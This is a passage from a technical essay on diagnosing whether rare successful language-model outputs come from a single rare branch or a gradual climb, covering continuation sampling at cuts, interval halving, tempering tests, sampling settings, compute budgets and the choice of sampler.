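When no continuation from a cut succeeds, an upper limit on V is usually enough. Suppose all 1,000 continuations from one cut fail, and 300 of 1,000 succeed from the next. V was then below about 0.003 at the earlier cut, so the interval between the two cuts contains at least half of the rise. If 10,000 continuations from the earlier cut had all failed, the interval would contain at least three quarters. A count of zero should be reported as an upper limit, because replacing it with a small number would create a jump of arbitrary size. The original success should be left out of the counts, because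 including it with 99 new continuations would guarantee an estimate of at least 1% at every cut.

Looking only at correct solutions can also mislead. Bachmann and colleagues prove that V rises on average along correct solutions, while its average across all outputs stays constant. A rising profile is therefore expected, because V must get from q to 1 in every success. A lucky guess can also look like a perfect separate mode. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random is right about once in a thousand attempts. V then stays at 0.001 until the answer appears and jumps to 1. Bachmann and colleagues found such late rises in up to 20% of correct solutions, depending on the model, and link nearly all of them to guessing. Ruling out guessing requires reading the correct solutions.

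If you pick the largest of many noisy jumps, you will also overestimate its size. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden drops in V, which they estimated from 64 continuations at every token. They flagged a drop if it exceeded 0.1 by at least 1.645 standard errors. If V were constant at 0.5, this rule would still flag about one position in 360, or one or two in a 500-token solution. They therefore generated new continuations from just before and just after the first flagged token of each failed solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the new continuations from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it.

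The procedure needs the same kind of fresh check, but it should not copy their rule for saving computation, which was to stop examining a solution once the estimate of V had been zero for 20 tokens in a row. In a rare success, that rule could discard the whole stretch in which V climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The length of the intervals also affects the result. On the graded prompt with its twenty even choices, the largest share is 1 with a single interval, 0.2 with five and 0.05 with twenty. Li and colleagues give a more realistic example, modeling problem solving as a random walk. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.4. At ε = 0.01, the two become distinguishable over a window of about 500 steps, however long the walk is. If a text of 10,000 steps were cut into tenths, all 500 steps would fit into one interval and look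 like a single jump.

Halving the interval with the largest share of the rise and measuring again distinguishes a rare branch from a tail. At a rare branch, one half keeps nearly the whole rise each time, down to a few tokens, while in a tail the rise is divided between the halves. *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses a similar search to find pivotal tokens, and notes that it is sure to find all of them only if V is nearly monotone. Otherwise, the search can miss some because a rise and a fall within one interval can cancel out. Stopping at the length of a phrase is sensible, because cutting "by contradiction" into its tokens could split one decision into several smaller ones.

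### Four supporting tests

One can run Metropolis–Hastings chains at the same tilt, starting some from ordinary outputs and others from successes, and compare their average rewards and the kinds of text they visit. If the two groups soon match on both, the move set connects the regions. Starting some chains in A also prevents the chains from matching only because none of them reached A.

Disagreement is harder to interpret, because suffix resampling can also get stuck when the successes form a rare tail, as it did on the graded prompt. The test is of little use with a pass-or-fail reward, because the reward then doesn't guide chains that start from ordinary outputs toward successes, and at λ = 13.8 a chain inside A accepts only one in a million failed proposals.

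The test statistic for a sweep of tilts is the steepest rise in average reward as λ increases, compared with the rise predicted from the spread of ordinary scores. As with the mixture of two normal curves, a jump indicates two groups of scores, which may not correspond to two regions of text. Unconverged chains can also produce a false jump or hide a real one. With a pass-or-fail reward, the test cannot distinguish a mode from a tail.

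A sweep also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), which extends the readability experiment, uses 19 tilts, with 200 chains of 32,400 retained states and 200,000 direct samples, or 6.68 million texts in all. When it divides these data into parts, it keeps each chain whole, which is sensible because neighbouring states in a chain share much of their text.

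With a pass-or-fail reward, the tester can write a short suspected opening into the output, as Zhou and Li did with Countdown, and compare the success rate with q. The result is misleading if the opening gives away most of the solution, or if the added text changes something else, such as the answer format. Neutral text and openings that do not lead to a solution are useful controls. Zhou and Li also checked that their openings gave no information about which of the possible solutions would follow. A high success rate shows that the opening is enough for the model to succeed, but the tester still has to measure how often the model writes it on its own.

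*Grouping successes and near misses.* If a share g of the successes and a share f of all ordinary outputs have the same opening, the average V after that opening is q × g/f, which can be estimated without sampling new continuations. Suppose q = 0.0001 and all ten successes open with the same substitution. If one in 5,000 ordinary outputs opens that way, V after the opening is about 0.5, and the opening is a rare branch. If one in ten does, V is about 0.001, and most of the difficulty comes after the opening.

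Any ten successes have something in common, so a tester who tries enough features will find one that seems to separate them from the failures. The tester should choose the feature using some of the successes and check it on others. A small sample can also miss a route entirely. A route that accounts for 20% of A's probability will be absent from ten successes 11% of the time. Grouping the successes works with a pass-or-fail reward, but recognising near misses requires a partial score or a careful reader. Many near misses at different stages suggest a tail, although an output that looks almost right may be a dead end.

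### Temperature, truncation and prompt wording

The result applies to a prompt and its sampling settings together, because p depends on both. Suppose the earlier mixed case, with one branch of probability 1/1,000 followed by ten even choices, has only two options at each point.

| Temperature | Probability of the branch | q | Branch's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 67% |
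| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 33 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% |

Options that are equally likely stay equally likely at every temperature, so temperature changes only the probabilities at the branch. A tester could therefore classify the same prompt's high-reward outputs as mostly a separate mode at temperature 0.5 and mostly a tail at temperature 2.

*Top-p truncation* can have a larger effect. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit, and drops the rest. With a limit of 0.9, the branch in this example disappears because the other option has 99.9% of the probability. q is then exactly zero, so no number of samples will produce a success. If the tester writes in the branch by hand, V is still 1/1,024 afterwards. The branch would look infinitely rare because of a setting, not the model's own probabilities. Zhou and Li sampled at temperature 0.7 with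 a top-p limit of 0.9, though they report that training narrowed the range of solutions under other settings too.

All continuations should use the settings that produced the original outputs, as they do in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. Otherwise V₀ and the later values belong to different distributions, and the shares have no clear meaning.

Rewording the prompt can remove a branch. If a prompt mentions the right substitution, the model may use it half the time. Vaguer advice may do little. When Zhou and Li asked their trained Countdown model for a different valid method, the share of solutions it found rose only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Raising the temperature to 1.0 had a similar effect, at 12.7%. One should repeat the test with a few paraphrases before calling a result a property of the problem.

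### What a full test costs

The table gives a budget for q = 0.0001 and outputs of about 1,000 tokens.

| Step | Texts generated |
|---|---|
| Ten successes by ordinary sampling | 100,000 |
| Three cuts in each success, 1,000 continuations per cut | 30,000 |
| Five halvings of the largest interval in each success, 1,000 continuations per new cut | 50,000 |
| Fresh check on three successes, with 10,000 continuations before the jump and 1,000 after it | 33,000 |
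| Total | 213,000 |

Halving an interval of 250 tokens five times reduces it to about eight. If continuations are on average half as long as full outputs, the whole test takes about 160 million tokens. With q = 10⁻⁶, the first step alone would take ten million outputs, and the fresh check would also need far more continuations to set an equally strict limit.

Testing every token would take much more compute, because a longer text has more places to cut and longer remainders to generate. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 combinations of model and problem, or about 2.5 GPU-hours each, generating only 64 continuations per token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* used about a million tokens per output.

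A tester can also begin by cutting a successful output halfway through and sampling 100 continuations. About 30 would succeed for the first invented profile and one for the second. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a version that takes even less compute to judge answers. It regenerates each answer from one cut and finds that correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. If V is high at the halfway cut, the difficulty lies in the first half, but the tester needs more cuts to tell whether V jumps at a branch or climbs gradually.

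Someone who needs only one good output has no reason to run the test, because its first step already produces ten. The test is worth running for someone who needs many more outputs from A, a precise estimate of q, or a sampler for a large set of similar prompts.

### Choosing a sampler

If V rises gradually, the sampler needs a good reaction coordinate. *A General Algorithm for Sampling Rare Events in Non-Equilibrium and Non-Stationary Systems* (2010) reports the general view that rare-event methods work best when the reaction coordinate is as close as possible to the committor. A candidate score can be checked against the values of V in the profile. The check should include failed outputs cut at the same positions, because V rises with text length along successful outputs, so even a token count would appear to predict it if failures were left out.

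If the model often succeeds but its chains rarely switch between lines of reasoning, Zhou and colleagues' entropy cuts may help. For rare branches, the choice of method depends mainly on whether anyone can specify how they begin.

| Finding | Suitable sampler | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | Best-of-N with a larger budget, or a more finely graded reward | The structure of A is unknown |
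| One rare branch with a known opening | Supply the opening, then use best-of-N | Misses successes that begin differently |
| One rare branch, with a list of possible openings | Divide the samples among the openings | Few tasks have such a list |
| One rare branch with an unknown opening | Best-of-N | Particles and tempering don't speed up the first success |
| Gradual rise that a score on unfinished text follows | Sequential Monte Carlo for outputs, weighted ensembles for q | Can miss a separate mode elsewhere in A |
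| Gradual rise that appears only in the scores of finished outputs | Multilevel splitting or parallel tempering | Needs moves that can correct early mistakes |
| Gradual rise with a pass-or-fail reward and no useful score | Best-of-N, or backtracking with a trained estimate of V | The estimate has to come from other prompts or many successes |
| Rare branch followed by a gradual climb | Supply the branch, then use sequential Monte Carlo | Needs both a known opening and a useful score |
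| Common successes, but chains that seldom change approach | Suffix resampling with entropy cuts | Rarely cuts at a one-in-a-million branch |
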